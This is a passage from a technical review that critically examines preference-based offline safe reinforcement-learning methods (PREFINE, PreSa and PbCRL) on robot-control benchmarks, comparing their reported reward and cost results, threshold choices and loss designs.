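| CarRun | 0.99 / 1.89 | 0.93 / 0.38 | 94% |
| DroneRun | 0.84 / 6.77 | 0.57 / 0.42 | 68% |
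| Mean, Safety Gymnasium (7) | 0.83 / 6.71 | 0.66 / 0.22 | 79% |
| Mean, Bullet Safety Gym (5) | 0.93 / 4.17 | 0.63 / 0.56 | 68% |

The reference policy was unsafe on every task, and PREFINE made it safe on all but CarCircle. On the half cheetah, the average number of steps over the speed limit fell from about 307 in 1,000 to about 6. The spread in the published cost after fine-tuning is more than twice the average (0.15 ± 0.33), so some runs probably broke the limit much more often than others.

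The abstract reports that constraint violations fell by "over 60%", and the introduction gives a range of 60% to 92%. The results table shows larger reductions in cost, from 73% on CarCircle to 99.7% on the walker, and the paper does not explain why these figures differ.

The claims about reward, by contrast, are too favourable. According to the abstract, PREFINE achieves its safety "while maintaining original reward behavior", and the results section describes the loss of reward as minimal. That is true for the ant and nearly true for CarRun, but it is hard to defend for BallRun, CarCircle, PointGoal, the swimmer and DroneRun, which each lost about a third or more of their normalised reward. PREFINE's stated objective was to match the reference policy's return at an acceptable cost, and it did both only for the ant.

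Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since a controller that earns reward by speeding has to slow down to be safe. BallRun looks like such a case. PREFINE's reward of 0.41 is low, but the best of the other four methods reached only 0.32. On the half cheetah the loss was avoidable, because the Constrained Decision Transformer had already reached a reward of 1.00 with almost no safety cost on the same data.

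The share of normalised reward that a controller keeps also differs from the share of raw return it keeps, because a normalised score of 0 stands for the lowest recorded return, which is rarely zero. If the recorded returns ran from 1,000 to 2,000, a fall in normalised reward from 0.95 to 0.41 would be a fall in raw return from 1,950 to 1,410. The controller would keep 43% of its normalised reward but 72% of its raw return. If the returns ran from −1,000 to 1,000, the same fall would take the raw return from 900 to −180. The percentages in the table are therefore useful for comparing methods on one task, but they do not mean that the ball covered 43% of the distance, and an average over tasks is only a rough summary.

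### PREFINE against a clone of the same safe trajectories

At the published settings, PREFINE's first update is close to behaviour cloning on the safe trajectories. Behaviour cloning is therefore the most informative baseline, since it learns from the same safe trajectories but uses no reference policy, unsafe trajectories or comparisons. The table gives each method's average scores and the number of tasks on which it was safe.

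| Method | Safety Gymnasium: reward / cost | Safe tasks (of 7) | Bullet Safety Gym: reward / cost | Safe tasks (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.52 / 3.25 | 2 | 0.64 / 0.59 | 4 |
| Bradley–Terry preference learning | 0.37 / 0.69 | 5 | 0.54 / 1.34 | 2 |
| SafeDICE | 0.53 / 0.59 | 6 | 0.54 / 0.82 | 4 |
| CPQ | 0.21 / 0.88 | 5 | 0.08 / 0.18 | 5 |
| PREFINE | 0.66 / 0.22 | 7 | 0.63 / 0.56 | 4 |

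In Bullet Safety Gym, PREFINE did no better than the clone. Both were safe on four of the five tasks, and their average rewards and costs were almost the same. PREFINE earned more reward on BallRun and CarRun. On CarCircle, the clone had a higher reward (0.77 against 0.54) and a lower cost (1.17 against 1.23). SafeDICE was the better choice on that task because it earned a reward of 0.62 and stayed under the cost threshold.

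Verma and colleagues write that behaviour cloning and Bradley–Terry preference learning have much lower fractions of safe tasks than PREFINE, but their results table contradicts this for cloning in Bullet Safety Gym. They also give SafeDICE's fraction there as 60%, while the table shows four safe tasks out of five, or 80%.

PREFINE's advantage comes from Safety Gymnasium, where it was safe on all seven tasks and earned more reward than the clone on each. The clone was safe only on the two goal tasks. Only Bradley–Terry preference learning rivaled PREFINE on reward. It scored 0.46 on PointGoal, compared with PREFINE's 0.40, and its cost was just under the threshold.

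The clone did surprisingly badly on the five runners. On the half cheetah it broke the speed limit on about 157 steps per episode, compared with only 23 in the trajectories it copied. Liu and colleagues' safe-only clones were under the limit on six of these seven tasks, though they had all the safe trajectories to learn from and somewhat different thresholds. PREFINE's lead in Safety Gymnasium may therefore partly reflect a weak baseline, either because 100 trajectories are too few to clone a runner safely or because of how Verma and colleagues trained the clone.

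### Whether the comparisons matter

PREFINE differs from the clone in that it starts from a policy that can already do the task and adds preference comparisons. Fine-tuning the reference policy with only the imitation term would separate these two effects. Verma and colleagues tested the comparisons without the imitation term but do not report the reverse, so they have not shown directly that PREFINE needs preferences.

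There is some indirect evidence that the comparisons with unsafe trajectories made the policies safer than imitation alone would have. On all five runners, PREFINE was safer than the safe trajectories it imitated. The half cheetah's safe trajectories have an average cost of 23, which corresponds to a normalised cost of about 0.60 over the three thresholds, and PREFINE scored 0.15. The figures are 0.68 and 0.13 for the ant, and 0.27 and 0.03 for the walker. Perfect imitation would only match the safe trajectories, and any remaining influence of the reference policy would make the controller faster. Something else must have reduced the speeding, most likely the comparisons with unsafe trajectories. The pattern did not hold outside the runners. PREFINE's cost was about the same as that of its safe trajectories on PointGoal and about three times as high on CarCircle.

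A sweep of the two weights on the walker supports the same conclusion. Verma and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.0 for the imitation weight $\lambda$, and 0.05, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.95 for $\beta$, which scales the comparisons. They tracked reward, cost and conditional value at risk, a measure of how costly the worst episodes are. A low $\lambda$ gave a safer policy that earned less reward, especially with a high $\beta$, while a high $\lambda$ gave more reward and more violations.

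More copying of the safe trajectories made the walker less safe, so copying is probably not what made PREFINE safe. The clone's result helps to explain why: trained to imitate the walker's safe trajectories, it was well over the limit, with a normalised cost of 3.21. On this task, imitation seems to preserve the ability to walk fast, while the comparisons slow the robot down. The comparisons probably matter more over 500,000 training steps than their small weight in the first update suggests.

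The sweep also shows how PREFINE trades reward against safety. The loss has no cost threshold, so a designer has to adjust $\lambda$ and $\beta$ until the behaviour looks right. Verma and colleagues say they chose both weights on a validation set but don't explain what it contained. The curves in their sweep show reward and cost during training, which are measured by running half-trained policies. So although PREFINE's training is fully offline, its tuning appears not to have been. Running half-trained policies is harmless in a simulator but risky on a real machine.

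### Training without the imitation term

Removing the imitation term leaves plain direct preference optimisation on the policy's own counterfactual actions. The resulting policy was safer than PREFINE's but much worse at its task. Verma and colleagues report that its return "collapses below 88%" within the first 10,000 training steps, a fiftieth of the full run. This could mean a loss of 12% or 88%, but they call the drop catastrophic and the policy overly conservative, which suggests the larger loss. They show a similar collapse for the hopper.

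This failure is expected from a loss that depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, because a runner can easily stop resembling a speeding one by standing still.

If the Bradley–Terry baseline is the direct method that one passage describes, it starts from the reference policy and has no imitation term, which makes it a second, broader test of the same point. Over the 12 tasks it averaged a normalised reward of 0.44, compared with PREFINE's 0.65. On the half cheetah it reached zero cost with a reward of 0.28. On the swimmer it did badly on both measures, with a reward of −0.03 and an unsafe cost of 1.25. On the ant, however, it kept a reward of 0.90 at a safe cost. Losing the imitation term therefore hurts performance on most tasks but not all, which a test on one or two robots would not show.

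### Does the loss of reward follow the data?

If PREFINE mostly imitates its safe trajectories, it should keep the most reward where those trajectories earn the most relative to the unsafe ones. The two clearest cases fit this prediction. PREFINE kept 87% of the normalised reward on the half cheetah, where the safe trajectories earn as much as the unsafe ones, and 43% on BallRun, where they earn about a quarter as much.

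The other tasks do not fit the pattern. In CarCircle, safe trajectories earn 39% more reward than unsafe ones, yet PREFINE lost 44% of the normalised reward. In the hopper task, safe trajectories earn 40% more, and PREFINE lost 29%. In the ant task, they earn 7% less, and PREFINE lost none. Across all 12 tasks, the rank correlation between the ratio of safe to unsafe returns and the share of reward that PREFINE kept is about −0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

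The returns of the unsafe trajectories only roughly indicate what the reference policy could earn. The clone is a better guide to what a policy can learn from the safe trajectories. Ranking the tasks again by the ratio of the clone's reward to the reference policy's gives a correlation of about 0.6 with the share of reward that PREFINE kept. BallRun is last in both rankings and the ant is first. Without CarCircle, where PREFINE did much worse than the clone, the correlation is about 0.75. Twelve tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the safe trajectories seem to account for much of the difference between tasks.

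Lucky starting positions in the data may explain part of the loss on PointGoal, where PREFINE kept only 63% of the reward even though the safe trajectories earn more than the unsafe ones. The simulator places the robot and its goals at random, so some episodes offer a direct path to the goal. Liu and colleagues point out that the dataset contains fast, violation-free trajectories that scored well because of such a start. PREFINE takes its preferred trajectories from the safe ones with high returns, so it probably selects many of these lucky episodes. Copying them teaches a robot more about driving straight to the goal when the path is clear than about handling obstacles.

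### How far the results depend on the threshold and the data

Verma and colleagues report that PREFINE's reward stayed high at all three thresholds and that its cost rose slightly as they relaxed the threshold. This rise is expected, because a looser threshold lets faster trajectories into the safe set. But the range they tested, from 30 to 50, is narrow. DSRL's thresholds for Safety Gymnasium run from 20 to 80, and a designer might well want a threshold of 0.

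They also varied the number of safe and unsafe trajectories on the ant and the walker, and reward and safety remained stable. This supports their choice of 100 and 20, the smallest numbers that had worked consistently across several tasks. But the ant and the walker are among the tasks where PREFINE did best. The test would have been more informative on CarCircle, where more data might have brought the cost under the threshold.

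It is doubtful that the published Bullet Safety Gym scores use thresholds of 30, 40 and 50. BallRun episodes last only 100 steps. A normalised cost of 3.88, averaged over those thresholds, corresponds to a raw cost of about 149 per episode, which is impossible if each step costs at most 1. With DSRL's standard thresholds for this simulator, 10, 20 and 40, the same score corresponds to a plausible cost of about 67. An appendix row labelled as the safety constraint instead lists 80 for BallRun, 40 for CarRun and 140 for DroneRun. These are the highest costs that Liu and colleagues found in each dataset, so Verma and colleagues may have copied them into the wrong row.

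How safe the fine-tuned policies are depends on which cost thresholds PREFINE's scores used. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a stricter limit of 10 on the Bullet Safety Gym tasks. If PREFINE's scores used thresholds of 30, 40 and 50, its policies for BallCircle, BallRun, CarRun and DroneRun had average costs of about 13 to 16, and all four would exceed that limit. If the thresholds were 10, 20 and 40, the average costs were about 6 to 7, and all four would meet it. In either case, retraining PREFINE on trajectories sorted using a limit of 10 could produce safer policies.

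Another problem is that no trajectory in the CarRun dataset has a cost above 40, so a threshold of 50 leaves no unsafe trajectories to learn from, and a threshold of 40 leaves at most those with a cost of exactly 40. This may be related to the identical mean costs that the paper lists for the safe and unsafe sets. CarRun is also an easy task. According to *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, its safety constraint hardly limits the reward. PREFINE's second-best result, keeping 94% of the reward on CarRun, is therefore weak evidence for the method.

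### Running time

On the walker, PREFINE took about 1.5 hours, while SafeDICE and CPQ each took more than 10. Verma and colleagues ran all the methods on the same hardware with matching network sizes and numbers of training iterations. They attribute the difference to PREFINE's single update per batch, since the other two methods also have to train cost models or match distributions. The saving holds if a trained controller already exists, which is the situation PREFINE is designed for, but the 1.5 hours cover only the fine-tuning. Training a reference policy takes extra time, and so does choosing the weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Trying all 16 combinations once would take 24 hours.

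No independent group appears to have replicated PREFINE since the paper came out in May 2026. Verma and colleagues have released their code and datasets, so other researchers could resolve most of the open questions with little effort. The most useful first experiment would be to train with the imitation term alone, starting from the same reference policies. At 1.5 hours per task, this would take less than a day for one seed and one threshold.

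## PreSa: reward preferences combined with safe-or-unsafe labels

PREFINE uses recordings sorted by safety, and its loss has no setting for how safe the controller must become. PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), a method by Gong and colleagues, adds such a setting and uses two separate judgements from a rater. The rater picks which of two segments shows better task performance, ignoring safety, and also labels each segment safe or unsafe. PreSa then trains the policy on both kinds of feedback at once, without a reward model, a cost model or reinforcement learning.

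The reward preference and the safety label can favour different drives. Suppose one driver pulls out in front of a van and clears a roundabout in six seconds, while another waits for a gap and takes fifteen. The first drive is preferred for reward but labelled "unsafe", while the second is labelled "safe". Raters don't have to judge which of two unsafe behaviours is worse, as they did for Safe RLHF.

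In the benchmark experiments, a program draws 10,000 pairs of segments for each DSRL task and labels the segment with more summed reward in each pair as preferred. But contrastive preference learning (CPL), which supplies PreSa's reward part, assumes that raters judge by regret. Gong and colleagues argue that both scores lead to the same best policy when rewards are frequent. That is reasonable for the best policy, but individual labels can still differ. By summed reward, for example, a drone that sprints and finishes pointing off the course outranks one that slowed down to turn.

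The program labels segments as safe or unsafe by scaling the episode's cost threshold to the segment's length. If the half cheetah may exceed its speed limit on 40 of 1,000 steps, a 64-step segment may contain 2.56 violations, so a segment with two fast steps is safe and one with three is unsafe. These labels are stricter than the threshold for the whole episode. An episode whose segments are all safe must be within the threshold, but an episode with 40 fast steps in a row is also within it, even though some of its segments are labeled unsafe.

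### Scoring a segment against the average

The safety part begins, like CPL, with the summed log-ratio $H_\theta(\zeta)$ of a segment $\zeta$. Multiplying by a constant $\beta$ gives the segment's score. PreSa subtracts the average score $z$ of the recorded segments and passes the result through the logistic function:

$$u(\zeta)=\beta H_\theta(\zeta)-z,\qquad p_\theta(\zeta)=\sigma\big(y_\zeta\,u(\zeta)\big),$$

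where the label $y_\zeta$ is $+1$ for a safe segment and $-1$ for an unsafe one. The number $p_\theta(\zeta)$ works as the probability of classifying the segment correctly. It is above one half when a safe segment scores above the average or an unsafe one below it. If a safe segment scores 2 and an unsafe one −1, the average is 0.5, the differences are $+1.5$ and $-1.5$, and $p_\theta$ is about 82% for both. The safety loss is the weighted average of $1-p_\theta(\zeta)$.

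This design comes from human-aware losses, a family that *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defined for language models. The family draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In this theory, people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, respond less to each further step away from it, and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. A human-aware loss subtracts a reference point from an answer's implicit reward and applies a value function that never decreases to the result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) belongs to the family, with the rejected answer's implicit reward as the reference point.

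Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived a new human-aware loss, KTO, which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on each answer instead of pairs. It matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. The term "human-aware" is a loose analogy with software designed around its hardware, and does not mean that the loss captures how people behave. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) extended this family of losses by adding people's distorted perception of probability.

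KTO's reference point is the model's average implicit reward over all the responses it might generate. An offline controller cannot produce new segments, so PreSa averages over the recorded ones and treats the result as a constant when computing each update. Removing the reference point raised PreSa's average normalised cost on the eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks from 0.81 to 1.93.

The logistic function matters as much as the reference point. It is nearly flat at both ends, so a segment that the policy classifies with great confidence, rightly or wrongly, has almost no effect on training. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to the pairs the policy gets most wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the flat ends help a model ignore mislabelled examples, but may also make it ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. This second effect is worrying for a controller, because a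 crash in the last second of an otherwise ordinary drive could be such an example.

The weights in the safety loss set how much the safe and unsafe segments count in total. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually give desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, and suggest a ratio below 1 where avoiding harm matters most. Gong and colleagues use a ratio of 0.1 in Bullet Safety Gym, so unsafe segments count ten times as much as safe ones, and a ratio of 2 in Safety Gymnasium, so safe segments count twice as much. The Bullet results depend on these weights. When Gong and colleagues removed them, the average cost on four tasks rose from 0.29 to 3.72 and the reward fell from 0.28 to 0.02.

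### From a safety loss to a constraint

Adding the safety loss to the CPL loss with a fixed weight would leave the designer guessing at the weight, as with PREFINE. Gong and colleagues turn it into a constraint instead. They first define a policy as acceptable if it classifies every segment correctly with a probability of at least $\delta$. Training then imposes the looser condition that the average probability reaches this level:

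$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\theta)\quad\text{while}\quad \mathbb{E}_\zeta\big[p_\theta(\zeta)\big]\ge\delta .$$

With $\delta=0.95$, the average allows one segment in twenty to be completely misclassified if all the others are classified perfectly, and those few could be the worst collisions.

A Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ joins the two parts:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\nu\ge0}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\theta)+\nu\big(\delta-\mathbb{E}_\zeta[p_\theta(\zeta)]\big).$$

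The multiplier rises while the policy classifies too few segments correctly and falls once the policy passes the required level. (In practice, the class weights also multiply each segment's term.) PreSa's multiplier depends on a quantity that can be computed from the recordings and two networks, whereas a multiplier on expected cost depends on something an offline algorithm can only estimate. This is the method's main attraction, but it means that $\delta$ is a required level of classification, not a limit on cost. The cost threshold affects training only through the labels.

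The roundabout example shows how reward preferences and safety labels can conflict. Suppose the faster drive were unsafe in every pair in the data, as it is there. CPL scales the log-ratios by a constant $\alpha$, and in Bullet Safety Gym PreSa uses $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=1$. To reach $\delta=0.95$, the safe drive must score 2.94 above the average and the unsafe one 2.94 below it. The policy then implies a chance of only $\sigma(-0.2\times5.88)\approx24\%$ that the rater prefers the fast drive, although the rater always does. This raises the CPL loss from 0.69 to 1.45. Ignoring the class weights, a multiplier of 2 would result in 84% correct classification, and maintaining 95% would require a multiplier of about 6.4.

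In plain CPL, the log-ratio of an action represents its reward advantage. In PreSa, the same log-ratio also has to separate safe from unsafe segments, so it is no longer a clean measure of either, and CPL's guarantee of finding the best policy for the raters' reward does not carry over. Reward preferences and safety labels conflict much less when both segments in a pair are safe or both are unsafe, because the safety part then raises or lowers both together and the comparison determines which ranks higher.

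Gong and colleagues first train PreSa's reference policy by behaviour cloning on all the segments, safe and unsafe. PreSa therefore starts from a policy that imitates the average behaviour in the dataset, whereas PREFINE starts from a controller that already earns a high reward.

### What the generalisation bound covers

Gong and colleagues prove a bound on how far classification on the training data can differ from classification on new data. Let $\hat F$ be the average of $p_\theta$ over $N$ labelled segments, and $F$ its expected value over fresh segments from the same source. With probability at least $1-\tau$, every policy in the class satisfies

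$$|F-\hat F|\le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_N+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}} .$$

The second term is small, about 0.01 for 20,000 segments and 95% confidence ($\tau=0.05$). The first contains the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$, which measures how well the policies in the class could fit random labels. If they could fit any labels, $2\mathfrak{R}_N$ would be 1, and the bound would be uninformative because $F$ and $\hat F$ both lie between 0 and 1. Gong and colleagues don't calculate $\mathfrak{R}_N$ for their networks. The proof also assumes independent segments, but the Bullet datasets average about 1,800 trajectories each, so 20,000 segments must include many from the same episode.

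Even a tight bound would cover only how well a policy classifies segments drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones. It would not support Gong and colleagues' claim that a policy which is safe by this measure "will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed". Because PreSa, like DPO, uses only relative scores, a policy could classify every recorded segment correctly while giving all of them a tiny probability. When deployed, it would then behave in ways that nobody has labelled.

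Small errors also lead the deployed policy into states missing from the recordings, where its next error may be larger. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves for simple imitation problems that, in the worst case, a deployed policy's cost can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. With discrete actions, the gap for ordinary behaviour cloning grows at most with the square of episode length, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). These results are about imitation, not PreSa, but they show why good scores on recorded segments alone cannot limit a continuous controller's cost.

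### Results on the DSRL tasks

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on all 38 DSRL tasks, with three cost thresholds and three random seeds for each. The main baseline is an adapted Safe RLHF, which learns reward and cost models from feedback and then trains a Constrained Decision Transformer on them. Another baseline merges the two judgements into one label, "good" if a segment is both safe and preferred and "bad" otherwise, and trains with only the safety part of PreSa. The table gives normalised reward and cost, followed by the number of tasks with an average cost of 1 or less.

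| Simulator | PreSa | Adapted Safe RLHF | Single merged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.25 / 1.23, safe on 15 | 0.32 / 1.70, safe on 8 | 0.03 / 1.22, safe on 14 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 0.41 / 0.81, safe on 7 | 0.59 / 1.49, safe on 2 | 0.23 / 1.27, safe on 5 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.32 / 0.51, safe on 9 | 0.37 / 1.25, safe on 2 | 0.00 / 0.09, safe on 9 |

PreSa was much safer than the adapted Safe RLHF but earned less reward in all three simulators. It was safe on 31 tasks, compared with 12 for Safe RLHF, and its driving results are the most convincing. The single merged label often led to policies that were safe because they did almost nothing. Gong and colleagues explain that many segments labeled "good" were safe but earned little reward, only slightly more than the segments they were paired with.

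PreSa's average cost across the 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks is over the limit, but the table in the paper's main text covers only ten of them and gives an average of 0.78, which is under the limit. (The ten costs listed there average 0.89.) The eleven tasks in the appendix average 1.54. They include the hopper, with a cost of 5.89, and the half cheetah, where PreSa scored 0.71 in reward and 4.11 in cost, which corresponds to breaking the speed limit on roughly 140 steps in 1,000.

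PreSa produces a safe policy far more often than the adapted Safe RLHF. Behaviour cloning on whole safe trajectories, which requires the true costs, was also safe on 31 tasks. In the short version published in 2026, Gong and colleagues state that PreSa earns higher rewards than the competing feedback-based methods while meeting the safety constraints, but the full results don't support a general advantage in reward. On the 11 tasks where both PreSa and Safe RLHF were safe, PreSa earned more on five and less on six, and its average reward was 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Safe RLHF.

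Part of the difference may come from the feedback each method received. When Gong and colleagues trained Safe RLHF's cost model on safe-or-unsafe labels alone, the method's cost on DroneCircle rose from 0.87 to 1.19, while its reward stayed at 0.61. PreSa, which also has only these labels for safety, had a cost of 0.54 and a reward of 0.72.

### Turning up the required safety level

The designer can trade reward for safety by adjusting the required level $\delta$. Gong and colleagues retrained PreSa on the Bullet tasks with five values of $\delta$.

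| $\delta$ | DroneCircle: reward / cost | BallRun: reward / cost | Mean of 8 tasks: reward / cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 / 2.21 | 0.35 / 1.94 | 0.51 / 2.54 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 0.59 / 1.83 | 0.22 / 0.43 | 0.47 / 2.00 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 / 1.43 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.47 / 1.88 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.54 / 1.13 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.46 / 1.68 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 / 0.72 | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 7 |

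On DroneCircle, raising $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95 cuts the cost by two thirds and the reward by only a tenth. On BallRun, the same change removes 95% of the cost but almost half of the reward. Most of that reward loss occurs by $\delta=0.65$, where the cost is already well below the limit, whereas DroneCircle becomes safe only at 0.95. A designer therefore cannot predict the cost from $\delta$ and has to run the trained policy to find out which value is enough. No value tested was enough for AntCircle, where the cost fell from 5.62 to 3.78 but stayed far over the limit.

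The cost threshold should be the more direct control, but changing it had little effect on the drone's behaviour in DroneCircle. With thresholds of 10, 20 and 40, the normalised costs were 1.34, 0.55 and 0.29. Multiplying these by their thresholds gives raw costs of about 13, 11 and 12, so the drone behaved similarly at all three thresholds and was unsafe at the strictest one, where its cost exceeded the limit. This happened because relaxing the threshold from 10 to 40 raised the number of segments labelled safe only from 4,625 to 5,739 out of 20,000, so the three training sets were nearly the same.

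PreSa is also more sensitive to its settings than Gong and colleagues suggest when they call it robust to $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They varied $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\delta$ and the balance between safe and unsafe segments one at a time on the eight Bullet tasks. Only the published combination was safe on average; the 13 alternatives all had an average cost above 1, from 1.19 to 2.83. If they chose the published combination by running the policies, their tuning was not offline, and PREFINE's does not appear to have been either.

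### Wrong labels, fewer pairs and missing pairs

To imitate raters' mistakes, Gong and colleagues flipped a random share of the labels on four Bullet tasks. With 10% of the safety labels flipped, PreSa remained safe on all four. With 30% flipped, it became unsafe on two, as the cost rose from 0.09 to 1.49 on BallRun and from 0.72 to 1.41 on DroneCircle. The reward also rose on both tasks. Even with 30% of the comparisons flipped, all four policies stayed safe, but the reward on DroneCircle dropped from 0.54 to 0.18.

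Mistakes in one kind of feedback therefore mostly harmed the outcome it describes, either reward or safety, which is a good reason to collect the two kinds separately. A team with a limited budget could assign its most careful raters to the safety labels. However, random flips are an easy test, because people are more likely to err repeatedly on the same borderline cases, and those errors don't average out.

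PreSa did not always handle noise better than the baselines, despite Gong and colleagues' claim that it did. With 30% of the safety labels flipped on BallRun, training on the single merged label produced a safe policy with a cost of 0.13. The same method had a cost of 4.79 with correct labels, which suggests that some of these results vary a lot between training runs.

The number of pairs affected safety but had little effect on reward. Across the eight Bullet tasks, the average reward stayed between 0.41 and 0.43 whether PreSa trained on 100 pairs or 10,000. The average cost was 2.01 with 100 pairs, 1.09 with 500 and 0.84 with 2,000, after which more data made little difference. Each pair needs three judgements, so 2,000 pairs need 6,000. At ten seconds each, that is about 17 hours of work, which is feasible for a real project.

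Removing pairs selectively did far more harm. Gong and colleagues deleted every comparison that an unsafe segment won, including those between two unsafe segments, as a designer might reasonably do so that training never rewards danger. The average reward on the Bullet tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.05, and the average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. Five of the eight policies were still safe, but mostly useless. AntCircle, for example, scored zero for both reward and cost. BallRun had a reward of −0.08, worse than the worst recording, and a cost of 5.46.

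Gong and colleagues conclude that comparisons carry useful information about reward even when the segments are unsafe. This is probably part of the explanation, since an unsafe segment can still show how to fly a drone. Having fewer pairs cannot be the whole explanation, because 500 unselected pairs worked much better. Another likely cause is that, after the deletion, both parts of the loss push the policy away from unsafe segments and never towards them. In datasets where most segments are unsafe, such as BallRun's, this could drive the policy away from nearly everything recorded. In Kim and colleagues' tests of SafeDPO on language models, deleting pairs with an unsafe winner helped, but only slightly.

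### Human judgements of simulated driving

Gong and colleagues also tested PreSa with human feedback, which Verma and colleagues did not do for PREFINE. Gong's team used two tasks in Highway, a simple driving simulator. In one, a car crosses an intersection with other traffic, and in the other it makes a U-turn. The goal in both is to reach the destination quickly without a collision.

People watched pairs of recorded segments and gave three kinds of feedback: which car did the task better, whether each was safe, and which they preferred overall, taking both into account. To keep one answer from influencing another, Gong and colleagues collected each kind in a separate run and shuffled the segments every time. They trained PreSa on the task comparisons and safety labels, and plain CPL on the overall preferences. Human evaluators then judged the resulting drives without knowing which method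 had produced them. Task scores are relative to PreSa's.

| Method | Intersection: task score / safe drives | U-turn: task score / safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa, separate judgements | 1.00 / 87% | 1.00 / 83% |
| CPL, overall preferences | 0.95 / 80% | 0.87 / 73% |
| Adapted Safe RLHF | 0.92 / 70% | 0.82 / 55% |

Separate judgements of reward and safety did better than a single overall preference on both tasks and both measures. This makes sense, because an overall preference doesn't show how much speed the rater would give up for safety, and it fixes that trade-off when the rater labels the data. With separate feedback, the designer can change $\delta$ and retrain without asking raters again. Dai and colleagues also found that raters of chatbot answers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately.

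But the study is very small, with 10 evaluation drives per method for each of three random seeds. If that means 30 drives on each task, PreSa had only two more safe drives than CPL at the intersection and three more on the U-turn, which could easily be chance. Its larger lead over Safe RLHF is more believable. Gong and colleagues do not report how many people gave feedback or how many pairs they labelled.

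The comparison with CPL also changes more than how feedback is requested. PreSa received three judgements per pair, two of them safety labels, while CPL received only one. PreSa's different loss may have helped too. The study therefore supports adding safety labels more clearly than it supports splitting a preference in two. Even with the safety labels, the evaluators judged about one in seven of PreSa's drives unsafe.

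## Learning a cost function from preferences before constrained training

PREFINE and PreSa train the policy directly on raters' judgements. The main alternative first fits a cost function to the judgements, then uses reinforcement learning to maximise reward while keeping the learned cost under a limit. Safe RLHF does this for chatbots. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) presents a version for robots, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL). Unlike the offline methods, PbCRL trains its policy by running it in a simulator.

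### A correct ranking with the wrong threshold

Suppose a robot is allowed an average of at most 20 collisions with obstacles per episode. Its policy produces four kinds of episode equally often, with 5, 10, 15 and 90 collisions. The average is 30, so the policy is unsafe.

Comparing the episodes in pairs would rank them correctly, but Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so they would not show where the limit of 20 falls.

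Li and colleagues also use a safe-or-unsafe label for each trajectory to fix the limit at a learned cost of 0, as Dai and colleagues did for chatbot answers. This still isn't enough, even when the scores rank every episode correctly and put each on the correct side of 0, as the invented scores below do.

| Episode | True collisions | Learned cost | Learned cost, unsafe episode raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
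| A | 5 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| B | 10 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| C | 15 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| D | 90 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | 30 | −0.1 | 0.15 |
| Limit | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The average learned cost is −0.1, so constrained training would accept this policy even though it has 50% more collisions than the limit allows. The labels show that episode D is unsafe, but not that it is 70 collisions over the limit. The constraint applies to the average, which depends on the size of that excess.

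Li and colleagues argue that control tasks are especially prone to this error because one failure often leads to more. A robot that has hit one obstacle is often still near others, so a few episodes accumulate very high costs and the cost distribution has a long right tail. A plain Bradley–Terry model tends to spread its scores more symmetrically and so underestimates the average cost. They observed this symmetry when a plain model scored 5,000 trajectories from a navigation task, but they don't derive it mathematically.

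The error also appears in the training results. On a task where a robot must press buttons, a policy trained with the plain model had an average learned cost of −0.51, under the limit of 0, but its true cost was 50.8, over the limit of 40. The plain model's accuracy was 82%, slightly better than PbCRL's 80%, so accuracy does not show whether a cost model will produce a safe policy.

### PbCRL's changes to the cost model

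PbCRL computes the cost $\hat C(\tau)$ of a trajectory by summing a learned cost for each step. Its loss has a Bradley–Terry term for the comparisons, a modified term for the safety labels and a term that rewards variation in the scores.

The modified safety term requires unsafe trajectories to clear the limit by a margin, which Li and colleagues call a dead zone. With $\epsilon=1$ for a safe trajectory, $\epsilon=0$ for an unsafe one and $w$ for the width of the dead zone, the term is

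$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\log\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))+(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\hat C(\tau)-w)\big].$$

Setting $w=0$ gives the plain model. SafeDPO's safety margin works similarly. If episode D has a learned cost of 2, the plain loss pushes that cost up with a strength of $\sigma(-2)\approx0.12$. With $w=1$, the strength is 0.27 and falls to 0.12 only when the cost reaches 3. If nothing else changes, D's learned cost therefore rises by one. The learned average becomes 0.15, and training now rejects the unsafe policy.

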